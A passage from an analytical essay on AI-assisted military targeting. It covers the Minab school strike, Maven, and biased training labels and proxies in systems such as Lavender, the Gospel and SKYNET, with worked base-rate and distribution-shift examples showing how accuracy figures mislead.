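People can still transfer judgement to a machine whose training is sound. They had to judge whether this building was a military target on 28 February, including whether the evidence was recent enough to act on. If commanders saw that the record was out of date and approved the strike to save time, as CNN's sources say, they made that judgement badly themselves rather than leaving it to a machine.

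The staff in Bloomberg's account are a different case. They expected Maven to alert them if the intelligence was stale, so they in effect took the absence of an alert to mean it was current, and nobody else considered the question. This fits the definition of a transfer, even though Maven, by its maker's description, was not responsible for the check. It also looks like automation bias, but the reported findings don't show how individual reviewers reached their decisions.

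People wrote the label in MIDB and failed to correct it, so that error did not require AI. An officer who trusts a ten-year-old index card also hands his judgement to the clerk who filled it in, and MIDB is closer to a card index than to a modern model. But Maven seems to have given reviewers a reason to believe that something had already checked the record. It also sped up the work of turning records into a strike plan, and an army that can process 1,000 targets in days is more likely to try. Reviewers could have checked the label independently, since anyone could open the school's website, but with a few minutes for each target and high confidence all round, they had little time and no particular reason to look.

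### Could AI have caught the error?

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than a human-led system, and that a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have prevented the strike. The technical part of this claim is sound. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Software can compare a 2013 image with a 2016 one and flag a new wall, and a language model with web access can search for an address in Persian and English in minutes. Searching for 1,000 targets this way would cost a tiny fraction of the price of one Tomahawk.

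Some targeting experts want software to compare target data with public sources such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. The Pentagon introduced an AI project along these lines in late June. Palantir built new tools after the strike became public. The tools re-examine the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it and look for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, a source told Bloomberg.

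But AI was already in use at Central Command in February, and it didn't catch the error. Albergotti writes that reviewers who notice an anomaly usually refer the target to computer vision, which compares images pixel by pixel. Reviewers who trust the label notice no anomaly, so they don't refer the cases where the software would help most. To save the school, the comparison would have had to run on every target by default and use a source other than MIDB. A model with access only to the official record would have identified the site as a naval facility, as the reviewers did. A simple link between two databases, without AI, would have brought the 2019 remark to the people who needed it.

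Public sources also have gaps. A village school may have no website, and a clinic that opened last month may not be on any map. If the tool finds nothing and displays "no inconsistencies", reviewers will be surer of a wrong label. The tool would be safer if it reported how much material it found to search, so that reviewers could tell an empty result from Tehran from one from a place with hardly any internet. An enemy can also plant false entries. If a map listing were enough to take a site off the target list, Iran could protect a launcher by registering a fake kindergarten beside it. If commanders came to distrust listings after a few such tricks, real schools would lose the protection.

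The warnings in MIDB and MARS suggest a further limit, since commanders who disregard one alert can disregard another. If the system only flags a stale record, the strike goes ahead unless someone intervenes. If it instead blocks the strike order until an officer signs for a recent image, an officer too rushed to check the record delays the strike rather than letting it proceed, and the signature shows who approved it.

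Checking targets also takes staff. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a moribund career field and said he could barely find people for it as early as 2017. If a new tool sent back 100 of 1,000 targets and each took an hour to resolve, the targeting staff would have to fit another 100 hours of work into the same few days.

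## Biased data: labels, stand-in measures and rare targets

Data is biased when its selection, labels or stand-in measures err systematically in one direction. Such data is wrong about a whole kind of person or place, whereas the Minab record was wrong about one building.

Suppose an army wants to know how many people live in each building of a town. If clerks mistype some figures, the random errors make some buildings look too full and others too empty, but over thousands of buildings most of the error cancels out. If the clerks never reached the eastern district, the data is incomplete, and a second trip would fix it. If they counted phone contracts instead of people, the data is biased. Nearly every figure is too low, and those for buildings full of children are furthest off. Counting more buildings the same way would make the army more confident in its figures without correcting the bias.

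A gap in the data can cause bias when the missing cases differ from the recorded ones. If the eastern district is missing from the records and is also the poorest, with the most people per room, an average from the rest of the town will understate how many people live there.

In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun distinguish a neutral sense of "bias" from a value-laden one. In the neutral sense, a self-driving car trained in London is biased towards London, which isn't a problem if it is only used there. In the value-laden sense, a biased system treats some groups unfairly, for instance by performing worse for one ethnicity or age group. States that raise bias at the UN mostly mean unfairness. In targeting, both senses often apply, since a system that keeps mistaking policemen for fighters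 is both inaccurate and unfair to policemen.

### Where bias comes from

Blanchard and Bruun trace bias to society, to data processing and algorithm development, and to use. Bias from society is in the data before engineers start working with it. A dataset may correctly record where an army found militants. But if the army watched some districts more closely, it found more militants there, and a model trained on those records will direct it back to the same districts. During processing and development, engineers and annotators can add bias through their choices, such as what a label means and what counts as a good result. Bias from use appears after deployment, when the setting differs from the one the developers had in mind or the system adapts to its users' preferences.

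*The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems* (Bode and Bhila, 2024) sorts much the same problems into preexisting, technical and emergent bias, a scheme from a 1996 paper by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum. These categories don't match SIPRI's exactly. SIPRI places labelling under data processing, while Bode and Bhila also find preexisting bias in labels, as when a developer assumes that any devout Muslim is an extremist. Better annotation software won't correct labels that reflect annotators' mistaken ideas about who the enemy is.

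Bode and Bhila also trace bias through a system's life, from data collection to design, use and post-use review. If reviewers miss the bias, the system's biased outputs become data for later decisions.

### Samples, labels and stand-ins

Sampling bias arises when the data don't represent the cases the system will be used on. Software for recognising protected buildings that was trained mainly on Western churches may fail to recognise places of worship built in other styles. Another example in SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* is a model trained on few examples of people in wheelchairs, which may not detect them when it estimates how many civilians are near a target. SIPRI cites figures that put people with disabilities at about 16 per cent of a population in peacetime and up to 30 per cent in conflict, so a sample from before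 a war will under-represent them once it has begun.

Label bias arises when labels are wrong in a consistent way. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024), on the Israeli military's digital tools, notes that Israel has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as terrorist groups and has detained people merely for membership. Human Rights Watch warns that a targeting model trained on such broad definitions would learn to look for people who resemble human rights workers, but it doesn't say that this has happened.

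A stand-in measure, or proxy, is something a system can record in place of what its users want to know. Armies need proxies most when the enemy wears no uniform. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, give the example of treating prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status in a place where migrant workers also use them. Similarly, men carrying rifles may be hunters or wedding guests.

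A stand-in measure can err in one direction, as with the software Israeli forces used to estimate how many civilians were in a building. In a Washington Post investigation of December 2024, republished by the NZ Herald, a soldier described the program, which his unit had to use for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts took the number of phones connecting to a nearby cell tower as the number of people in the district, and divided it by the district's estimated number of residents. If the result for a building was 25 per cent or less, a traffic light turned green, and the building could go to a commander for a decision.

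Suppose 500 of a district's 1,000 residents are still there. If 200 of them are children without phones, and half of the other 300 have a flat battery, 150 phones connect. The program shows 15 per cent and a green light, though half the residents remain. A few people carry two phones, which raises the figure, but Human Rights Watch notes that Israel had cut Gaza's power lines and that bombing had badly damaged the phone network. Both lower the figure and make bombing more likely. The soldier thought that telephoning residents, as the army might have done without AI, would have been more accurate but much slower.

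### When fighters are rare

Even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms if the people it is meant to identify are rare. In an invented population of 1,000,000 adults, 2 per cent, or 20,000, are fighters. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 980,000 people would flag 18,000 fighters and 49,000 others. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are fighters, would be 18,000 out of 67,000, or about 27 per cent.

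The same classifier looks excellent when measured by accuracy, the share of all the adults it classifies correctly, which is about 95 per cent. But a program that flagged nobody would score 98 per cent. This is one reason models do badly on rare classes, a problem Bode and Bhila call class imbalance. Unless developers correct for it, a model can score well in training without learning to recognise rare cases such as surrender. SIPRI warns that datasets often contain too few examples of it.

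If the engineers cut the rate of wrong flags from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the classifier flags only 9,800 other people, and precision rises to 65 per cent. But suppose a quarter of the 20,000 people labelled "fighter" are really police or civil-defence staff, and the classifier flags them at the same rate as real fighters. Then 4,500 of its 18,000 apparent successes are mistakes.

| | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | True precision | Precision in the test |
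|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% wrong flags, correct labels | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27% | 27% |
| 1% wrong flags, correct labels | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% | 65% |
| 1% wrong flags, a quarter of "fighter" labels wrong | 13,500 | 14,300 | 49% | 65% |

The test result is still 65 per cent because the test compares the classifier's flags with the labels. If the classifier flags a policeman whose label is "fighter", this counts as a success. Testing on more people with labels from the same source gives the same result, so a test against biased labels cannot reveal the bias.

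The test can even give a corrected classifier a lower score. If the engineers stopped the classifier from flagging those police and civil-defence staff, its true precision would rise from 49 to 58 per cent, but its test score would fall from 65 to 58. The share of "fighters" it caught in the test would also fall, from 90 to 67.5 per cent. A team that judged its work by the test would probably undo the change.

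To find the bias, someone has to relabel a sample of flagged people, using the legal definition of who may be attacked and evidence from outside the system. This takes time and may require collecting more information about people who have done nothing wrong.

Correct labels alone wouldn't make the list safe to act on. To reach 90 per cent precision, matching the 0.9 threshold in the earlier launcher example, this classifier could flag no more than about 0.2 per cent of the people who aren't fighters.

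### How Lavender learned and what it scored

*‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and its sister site Local Call, relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war in Gaza. They said that the Lavender system gave almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for those characteristics in everyone else.

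A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, suggests what such characteristics might be. Its "target machine" raises a person's score for being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or for often changing phones or addresses. People told the Washington Post that Lavender used factors like these. Getting a new phone every few months may be a sign of hiding in peacetime, but in a war that has driven most people from their homes, it is also a sign of being a refugee.

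Sources differ on the training method. The Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* describes supervised learning from labelled data. Human Rights Watch, drawing on a February 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of data science, believes that Lavender, or a tool with the same technology, uses positive-unlabelled learning. In the second method, developers start with some people labelled as militants and a much larger unlabelled group, most of them civilians. If the model flags someone from the larger group, it may have found an undiscovered militant or made a mistake, and developers can't tell which from the training data.

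The most direct evidence of label bias comes from a source who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender. He told +972 Magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil-defence workers in the training data. His main worry was that the error would spread well beyond the people who were mislabelled, because a model that learns from a rescue worker's calls will flag others who make similar calls. The invented example above leaves out this effect, so it understates the classifier's errors.

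### The 90 per cent check

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand. They found 90 per cent correct, according to +972 Magazine, and the army then authorised sweeping use of the lists. Because the sample contained only people the system had flagged, this figure measures precision, the share of flagged people who were correctly flagged. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were wrongly marked. They make up only 0.16 per cent of Gaza's residents, so even a very low false-alarm rate can put thousands of people in danger.

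If the sample was 400 people, chance could have moved the result by about three percentage points either way, but the definition the checkers used could have moved it much further. +972 Magazine says in one place that the check measured affiliation with Hamas, and in another that it showed 10 per cent were not in Hamas's military wing. These are different tests, because Hamas also ran Gaza's government and a police clerk could be affiliated without being a fighter. If the checkers counted such people as correct, the share who were fighters was below 90 per cent.

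The figure also applies only to the threshold in force when staff took the sample. A senior officer identified as B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", while superiors shouted for more. At times the army also defined an operative more broadly, and the machine then included police and civil-defence staff. Suppose the first 10,000 names on a list are 90 per cent right, and a lower threshold adds another 10,000 that are 60 per cent right. The whole list is now 75 per cent right, but anyone still quoting the original check would believe it was 90 per cent right.

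B. blamed most of Lavender's mistakes on phones that a militant had passed to a son, a brother or some other man. If he is right, using a phone as a stand-in for its owner did more harm than the loose label. But staff could recognise the bombing of a militant's brother as a mistake, whereas under a broad definition of "militant" they would have counted the bombing of a policeman as a success. B.'s experience is therefore poor evidence of how much harm the label did, though it is good evidence about the phones.

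The 20-second check that a target was male relied partly on listening to a voice, so it would detect that a man had passed his phone to his wife but not that he had passed it to his son.

### The army's reply and the later reporting

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In its published reply to the Guardian, it denies using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one, and calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. In a longer explanation, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) adds that an authorised intelligence officer must approve each target after an analyst has independently checked it, and that a listing in Lavender can never be the sole basis for an attack.

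The army's denial of prediction is hard to reconcile with the lecture by Unit 8200's head of data science. +972 Magazine quotes him saying that his team ranked people and set the threshold, though he also stressed that humans made the final decisions. He may have been describing a different tool. The army's statement about procedure is easier to reconcile with the officers' accounts, since staff can skip a review that the rules require.

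According to the explanation, the tools also rely on sources that intelligence analysts have already "gathered, assessed, and categorized". Even if Lavender is only a database, earlier analysts' categories determine what the next analyst sees. If an earlier analyst wrongly classed a civil-defence worker as Hamas, cross-referencing will find the entry faster but won't correct it.

Three people familiar with the systems supported +972 Magazine's central claim, telling The Washington Post that Lavender scored people on how likely they were to belong to a militant group. But human review seems less uniform in the Post's account. Vetting a recommendation from Lavender or its sister system, the Gospel, took between three minutes and five hours. The army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. In some cases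 poorly trained soldiers attacked without any corroboration, and at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male. The 20-second check was therefore probably one of several practices, and its use across the whole campaign is unproven.

Some soldiers also worried about what the corroboration proved. Facial recognition seemed accurate in matching people in their homes with pictures in the Lavender database, but a match confirms only that a man is the one in the database, not that he is still an active militant or ever was one.

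The evidence that Lavender scored people is strong, because officers told two newsrooms that it did and the unit said the same in a lecture. The claim that its developers trained it on civilians' data is plausible but rests mainly on one unnamed person's account.

### The Gospel

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, greatly increased the number of structures proposed as targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. The army announced in November 2023 that the system had helped to bomb 12,000 targets. According to the Washington Post, the Gospel gathers estimates from hundreds of algorithms, which analysts can query.

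One of them searched satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging for buried rockets, and did a week's work in 30 minutes. The fabric is a stand-in too, but an analyst can look at the photograph and see whether someone has dug there. Family homes are harder to check. Human Rights Watch, citing media reports, lists the homes of suspected militants among the Gospel's categories. If the suspicion comes from Lavender and is wrong, the home is wrongly listed too, and the analyst can't correct the error by looking at the building.

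Human Rights Watch also lists "power targets", civilian structures that the army reportedly attacked to shock the population into pressuring Hamas. Better data wouldn't remove these from a target list, because someone decided to include them.

Daily reports to senior commanders on potential targets didn't show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. An analyst could click through to the evidence, but one former official doubted that even the people preparing the reports knew where a finding came from. A commander who can't tell may mistake an algorithm's estimate for an informant's report, or count two outputs from the same data as two independent sources.

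### SKYNET

In its SKYNET programme, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, looked for a much rarer group, al-Qaeda couriers. *SKYNET* (2012), a set of secret NSA slides that Edward Snowden leaked, examines whether software can start from "a handful" of couriers' phones and find others that behave similarly. The programme used phone metadata, such as where phones travelled, and scanned about 55 million phone identifiers in Pakistan.

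With so few known couriers, the model could learn only what they had in common. These were also the couriers the agency had managed to identify, and more careful ones may have behaved differently.

NSA's *SKYNET* reports a test in which the model missed half the couriers and had a false-alarm rate of 0.18 per cent. Adding identifiers from another source to the training data cut that rate to 0.008 per cent. If the test results held for the whole country, with 55 million phones, the model would wrongly flag about 99,000 phones at the first rate and 4,400 at the second. With a hypothetical 1,000 couriers, it would find 500. Its precision, the share of flagged phones that belonged to couriers, would then be about 0.5 per cent at the first rate and 10 per cent at the second.

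The NSA also counted how many of the model's top 100 phones it was already monitoring (“tasked”) and found 46 times as many as chance would give. The slides call the high number “hopefully indicative” of good performance. It suggests that the model had found a real pattern, but agreement with the agency's existing suspicions can't show whether those suspicions were right.

The slides identify Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as a member of al-Qaeda. The Intercept's *U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist* (2015) reports that he had covered the Taliban and al-Qaeda throughout his career and had interviewed Osama bin Laden. A reporter who travels to meet militants will leave phone records much like a courier's. But the slide also lists a terrorist watch-list number for Zaidan, so people may have labelled him before the model did. If so, the error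 was in the label, and a later model trained on it would flag more journalists. SKYNET was a way of finding people to investigate, and the slides' results don't show that a score led to anyone's death.

### Human analysts are biased too

Defenders of these systems can reply that people are biased too, and perhaps more so in wartime. B. made this argument to +972 Magazine, saying that everyone in his unit had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. He said the machine did the job coldly, and he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago".

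An angry analyst may see a militant in every young man, and may judge the same file differently on Monday and Friday, while a model gives it the same score each time. Engineers can also change one label, run the model again and see which names drop off the list, which nobody can do with an analyst. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, accepts that AI could improve military targeting but concludes that Israel used it more for speed than for accuracy.

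B.'s own account shows the limits of this defence. The scoring may have been free of emotion, but the people who lowered the threshold were under pressure to supply more targets. Their state of mind affected thousands of cases at once, whereas an angry analyst affects only the files he handles.

Acheson (2025), in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, argues that AI both replicates and amplifies human bias. One way it can amplify bias is by making analysts' judgements more uniform. Analysts with different prejudices will disagree about some names, which alerts a supervisor to check those names again. The supervisor loses that warning when the analysts all rely on one model's scores, just as when reviewers all rely on one database record. Bode and Bhila cite research suggesting that people can adopt a system's bias and repeat it after they stop using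 the system.

Replacing people can also remove those best placed to notice an error. The Washington Post reports that Unit 8200 cut its Arabic specialists while engineering and technical staff doubled to 60 per cent of the unit. An internal audit found that some of the Arabic-language software didn't recognise key slang, and people familiar with an audit said that one program's predictions were less accurate than a human officer's. The machine was clearly faster on the satellite photographs, but its speed doesn't show whether it was more accurate.

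A fair comparison would give analysts and the model the same files. A separate group, who didn't know which had produced each answer, would then check the answers against the legal definition of a fighter. Neither the Israeli army nor its critics have published such a comparison for Lavender. The 90 per cent check had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether the analysts would have done better or worse than Lavender.

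## Context-insensitivity: using a model outside the setting it learned from

Context-insensitivity is a model's failure to account for the same signal meaning something different in another place, time or culture. Data from one place can be complete and unbiased and still mislead a model's users elsewhere. A fair comparison of Lavender with human analysts would show which did better in Gaza, but not how either would do in another war.

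Suppose an army spends a year in one province checking every group of men its drones see digging beside a road at night. Of 200 groups, 180 turn out to be burying bombs. The records are complete and correctly labelled. In the next province, the days are hotter, road crews work at night, and only 5 groups in 200 are burying bombs. A model trained on the first province's records would still give each group a score of 0.9, when the correct figure is 0.025. Another year of records from the first province would not correct this. The numbers are invented, but Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* notes that road crews in some countries often dig at night because it is cooler.

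### Changes in inputs, frequency and meaning

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. The inputs can change, the targets can become rarer or more common, or the meaning of a signal can change.

Snow changes the model's inputs. A soldier who knows a type of launcher may well recognise it under snow, but the white background and softened outline may match none of the patterns the model learned. The model estimates P(*y* | *x*), the probability of label *y* given image *x*. Snow does not change the correct label for any given image, but the model must now label images unlike any in its training data. The obvious remedy is to add labelled pictures of launchers in snow to that data.

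A change in how common a type of vehicle is can make a model's score wrong even when every vehicle looks the same as before. Suppose half the vehicles in the training images were launchers, and the model gives one vehicle a well-calibrated score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1 that it is a launcher. Because launchers and other vehicles were equally common, those odds come entirely from the picture. In a new area where one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, the odds are 1 to 99 before anyone looks at the picture. The picture multiplies them by nine, to 9 to 99, which is a probability of about 8 per cent. Engineers can correct the score with this arithmetic if they know how common launchers are in the new area, but at the start of a war intelligence staff are still trying to find that out.

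With the road crews, the meaning of the digging changes. The model has correctly detected men digging at night, so a sharper camera won't help. The model would need information from outside the image, such as the highway department's work schedule.

War can also change what a signal means. Frequent changes of phone number reportedly count against people in Gaza, but Just Security notes that civilians there often change numbers because military operations have left them without their phones or service. In an invented example, 2,000 of 100,000 adults are fighters, and in peacetime 40 per cent of fighters and 2 per cent of civilians change numbers within six months. That makes 800 fighters and 1,960 civilians, so 29 per cent of the people who change numbers are fighters. If bombing raises the rates to 60 per cent of fighters and 50 per cent of civilians, 1,200 fighters and 49,000 civilians change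 numbers. Only 2.4 per cent of them are fighters, hardly better than the 2 per cent expected from picking adults at random. The army's own operations have made the signal nearly worthless, but a model trained before the war will go on using it.

Just Security's third example is a rule that marks any object flying towards the user at more than 300 knots as a potential threat. The rule works where no civilian aircraft fly, but elsewhere it also marks airliners, which often fly faster than that and sometimes head towards military bases. An officer can read a hand-written rule and see that it won't suit an area near an airport, but a machine-learning model can learn the same assumption from its training examples without anyone having written it down.

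### Maven outside the desert

Maven's developers started with drone video from the Middle East and nearby wars, where US drones were flying. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of the programme, *Project Maven* (2026), reports that the image models' success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that in Ukraine the models failed to recognise tanks, or objects in snow, and that detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The models also couldn't distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were no use for assessing damage.

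The most quoted figures come from Bloomberg. *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results* (York, 2024) relays that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven managed about 60 per cent, and only 30 per cent in snow. Military Times attributes the numbers to Pentagon data and puts Maven below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Neither account gives a figure for soldiers in snow, so the comparison doesn't show how much worse Maven was than people in those conditions.

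A success rate for tanks also leaves out false alarms. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, an area of 100 square kilometres would yield 1,000 false detections. If the area held 50 tanks and Maven found 60 per cent of them, 30 of 1,030 detections would be real, a precision of about 3 per cent before anyone checked them.

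These figures are old. CSIS wrote in 2026 that Maven Smart System had improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but it was describing the map and command platform, not the image models that feed it, and it gave no new recognition score. Manson reports that by 2025 a Maven model could recognise a Chinese destroyer well enough for a demonstration to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Yet she told The Wire China that, despite an enormous amount of data, accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be". The 60 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to Maven today, but the Pentagon has not published a better one.

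In some conditions the models have done better than people. Just before one US drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the developers ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, recounts that during a raid in Maven's early days an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. At the time, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. A model can catch what people miss, but these two cases don't establish how often it does so or how many false alarms it raises.

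### The Air Force test and misplaced confidence

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the second task, while its confidence was 90 per cent.

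The test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles at once, so it can't show which change caused the poor result. Simpson reported the result in a talk, without giving the number of images or how many of the errors were missed missiles rather than false alarms. The result is good evidence that a score can be badly wrong after a change that a person might think minor, but it gives little indication of how often this happens.

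Such a mistake can greatly increase the expected harm of a decision. In the earlier example, a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed launcher, so the threshold is 0.9. If a score of 0.9 is right, striking and holding fire have the same expected harm. If the true probability is 25 per cent, the expected harm of striking is 0.75 × 9, or 6.75, against 0.25 for holding fire. An officer who followed the threshold would then choose the option with 27 times the expected harm.

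Confidence can stay high partly because of how many models compute it. The model gives each label a raw score for how well the image matches it. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. With two labels, only the difference between the scores matters. If an image scores 4 for "launcher" and 1 for "lorry", the launcher's share is *e*⁴ / (*e*⁴ + *e*¹), or about 0.95. If a snow-covered haystack matches both labels badly and scores −6 and −9, the launcher's share is still about 0.95. The model has no label for "neither", and training corrects its mistakes only on the training images.

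Engineers need labelled images to adjust the scores to match how often the model is right. An army entering unfamiliar terrain has few or none from there, so it can't tell whether the old adjustment still holds. Scores are therefore least trustworthy in such terrain, which is also where officers have the most reason to want them. Raising the threshold is not a reliable fix either, because if the haystack scores as high as a real launcher, the new threshold will remove both or neither.

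A much smaller change than a move to a new continent can also alter models' scores. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests satellite-image models on familiar scenes and sensors, but degrades the images in ways that the atmosphere or a faulty sensor might. Models that scored almost the same on clean images lost both accuracy and calibration, and their ranking changed. An army that bought the top-ranked model on clean images might therefore have picked one of the worse ones for haze.

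Engineers can add a second program that measures how far a new image is from the training images and warns the user when the distance is large. This program could flag the snow-covered haystack, but it wouldn't flag the road crew, because the pictures from the two provinces may look the same.

### Satellite images across regions and years

Public benchmarks let researchers study these shifts without access to classified systems. *WILDS* (2020) includes a satellite test called FMoW-WILDS, in which a model sorts images into 62 types of building or land use, such as shopping malls and road bridges. Models learn from images taken between 2002 and 2013. Researchers then compare their accuracy on 11,327 other images from those years and 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. They also report accuracy in the worst of five regions, because an average can hide low accuracy in one region. A model that was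 right 70 per cent of the time on nine tenths of the images and 30 per cent of the time on the rest would still average 66 per cent.

In the experiments in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), models generally performed worst on images from Africa. Africa had few training images, but Oceania had even fewer, so the number of images can't fully explain the result. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) points out a weakness of worst-case scores in a companion benchmark of wildlife camera images: some locations have only a handful of images, so a single error can decide the score. A commander who tests a model on five photographs of a new town has the same problem.

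Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *OT on the Map*, tested whether the accuracy a model loses in a new country can be predicted before it is used there. One experiment used 152,196 images from 25 countries in the same satellite collection. They trained a model on one country, tested it on another, and compared it with a model trained on the second country. If the local model is right 60 per cent of the time and the imported one 45 per cent, the relative loss is 15 points out of 60, or 25 per cent. They then estimated how different each pair of countries was, using only coordinates and a model that had learned from geotagged photographs what places are like. The estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.65 with the losses, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. Geographic distance predicted the losses less well. An army could use such estimates to decide where to collect images before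 a war, but they are too rough to certify a model for a particular country.

The image network in that experiment is an old design. Newer foundation models learn from a vast body of data before engineers adapt them to a task. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (2026) tested one on crops across three continents and found a performance gap between regions comparable to the losses of earlier models. But much of the loss came from images taken in the wrong part of the growing season, which users can correct by choosing other dates. Some failures that seem to come from a change of region may therefore be easy to fix, if someone works out the cause.

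Tests closer to combat are still scarce. *SULAND v2* (2026), a study of software that looks for landmines on the ground, notes that few researchers have tested such detectors on unfamiliar soil, light or locations. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) includes frames from Ukrainian war videos, and footage from France and Norway with bad weather and camouflage. The choice of labels can also make a test easier than the task it is meant to represent. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) took detectors trained on civilian images, tested them in a military setting, and merged cars, buses and tanks into one class, "vehicle". That is a sensible way to test whether a detector notices vehicles at all, but a high score wouldn't show that it can tell a bus from a tank.

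### What current general models can see

General models such as GPT and Claude have learned from far more varied images than Maven's early detectors, including images of snow and jungle. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that the language models in Maven speed up other steps and do not find targets in images. Their ability to interpret images still matters because armies may want to use them for that too.

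*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 puzzles that require looking back and forth across an image, such as counting separate regions. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6 per cent, while people solved 96.1 per cent. OpenAI has released stronger models since, but *HumanSightBench* (November 2026) still found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy.

Models now do better than people on some spatial questions. *FlowBench* (2026) tests whether models and people can work out where things are in a scene after an imagined movement. On questions about relations, such as which object is closer, GPT-6 Astra was right 94.2 per cent of the time and people 87.2 per cent, though the two answered different subsets of the questions. People did worst when the movement changed the right answer, mostly because they failed to update their picture of the scene, so human reviewers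 can also miss a change of context.

### Retraining for a new war

The best counterargument is that engineers can retrain a model when it fails, as they did in Ukraine in 2022. US staff gathered new satellite images and had the companies that supplied the algorithms retrain the models overnight, Manson told Bateman. Detection scores started to recover, though she told The Wire China that this took time. The Pentagon's planned regional computing centres, which would fine-tune models on local equipment, should make retraining quicker.

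Ukraine was also a favourable case because long columns of Russian tanks were driving towards Kyiv in view of US satellites. The developers had plenty of examples and little doubt about whose tanks they were. An enemy that hides its vehicles provides far fewer examples. The director of a Ukrainian drone company told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of its targets because they are camouflaged.

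Training one algorithm may take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, and the US had about two dozen algorithms in use for Ukraine. If each needed that many new images and each label took one minute, the work would take 4,000 hours, or a 40-hour week for 100 people. The labellers also have to recognise what the images show. Maven's developers first used volunteers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes scrawled expletives on the pictures. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. The war against Iran opened with its heaviest day of strikes, so labels finished even a week later would have come too late for those strikes.

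Armies can prepare in peacetime, as the US has done by collecting imagery of Chinese vessels on a large scale since 2023, but many problems remain. For example, a drop of sea spray on the lens can interrupt tracking, especially if a drone boat has only one camera. Developers can also generate artificial images from real ones, as Defense One reports. These may help with new angles or weather, but they can't reliably depict a weapon that nobody has photographed. Whatever images developers train on, they need a separate set from the new theatre, with independently confirmed labels, to test whether the retrained model works and whether its confidence scores can be trusted.

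Retraining is much harder when the meaning of a signal has changed. Ten thousand more pictures of men digging at night won't help unless somebody finds out which of the men were burying bombs. That takes patrols, interviews or people who know the district, and the meaning of digging at night may change again when the road is finished. Larger models might have an advantage over a narrow detector if their training data includes the fact that road crews in hot countries work at night, but that data wouldn't show whether a crew was due on this road tonight.

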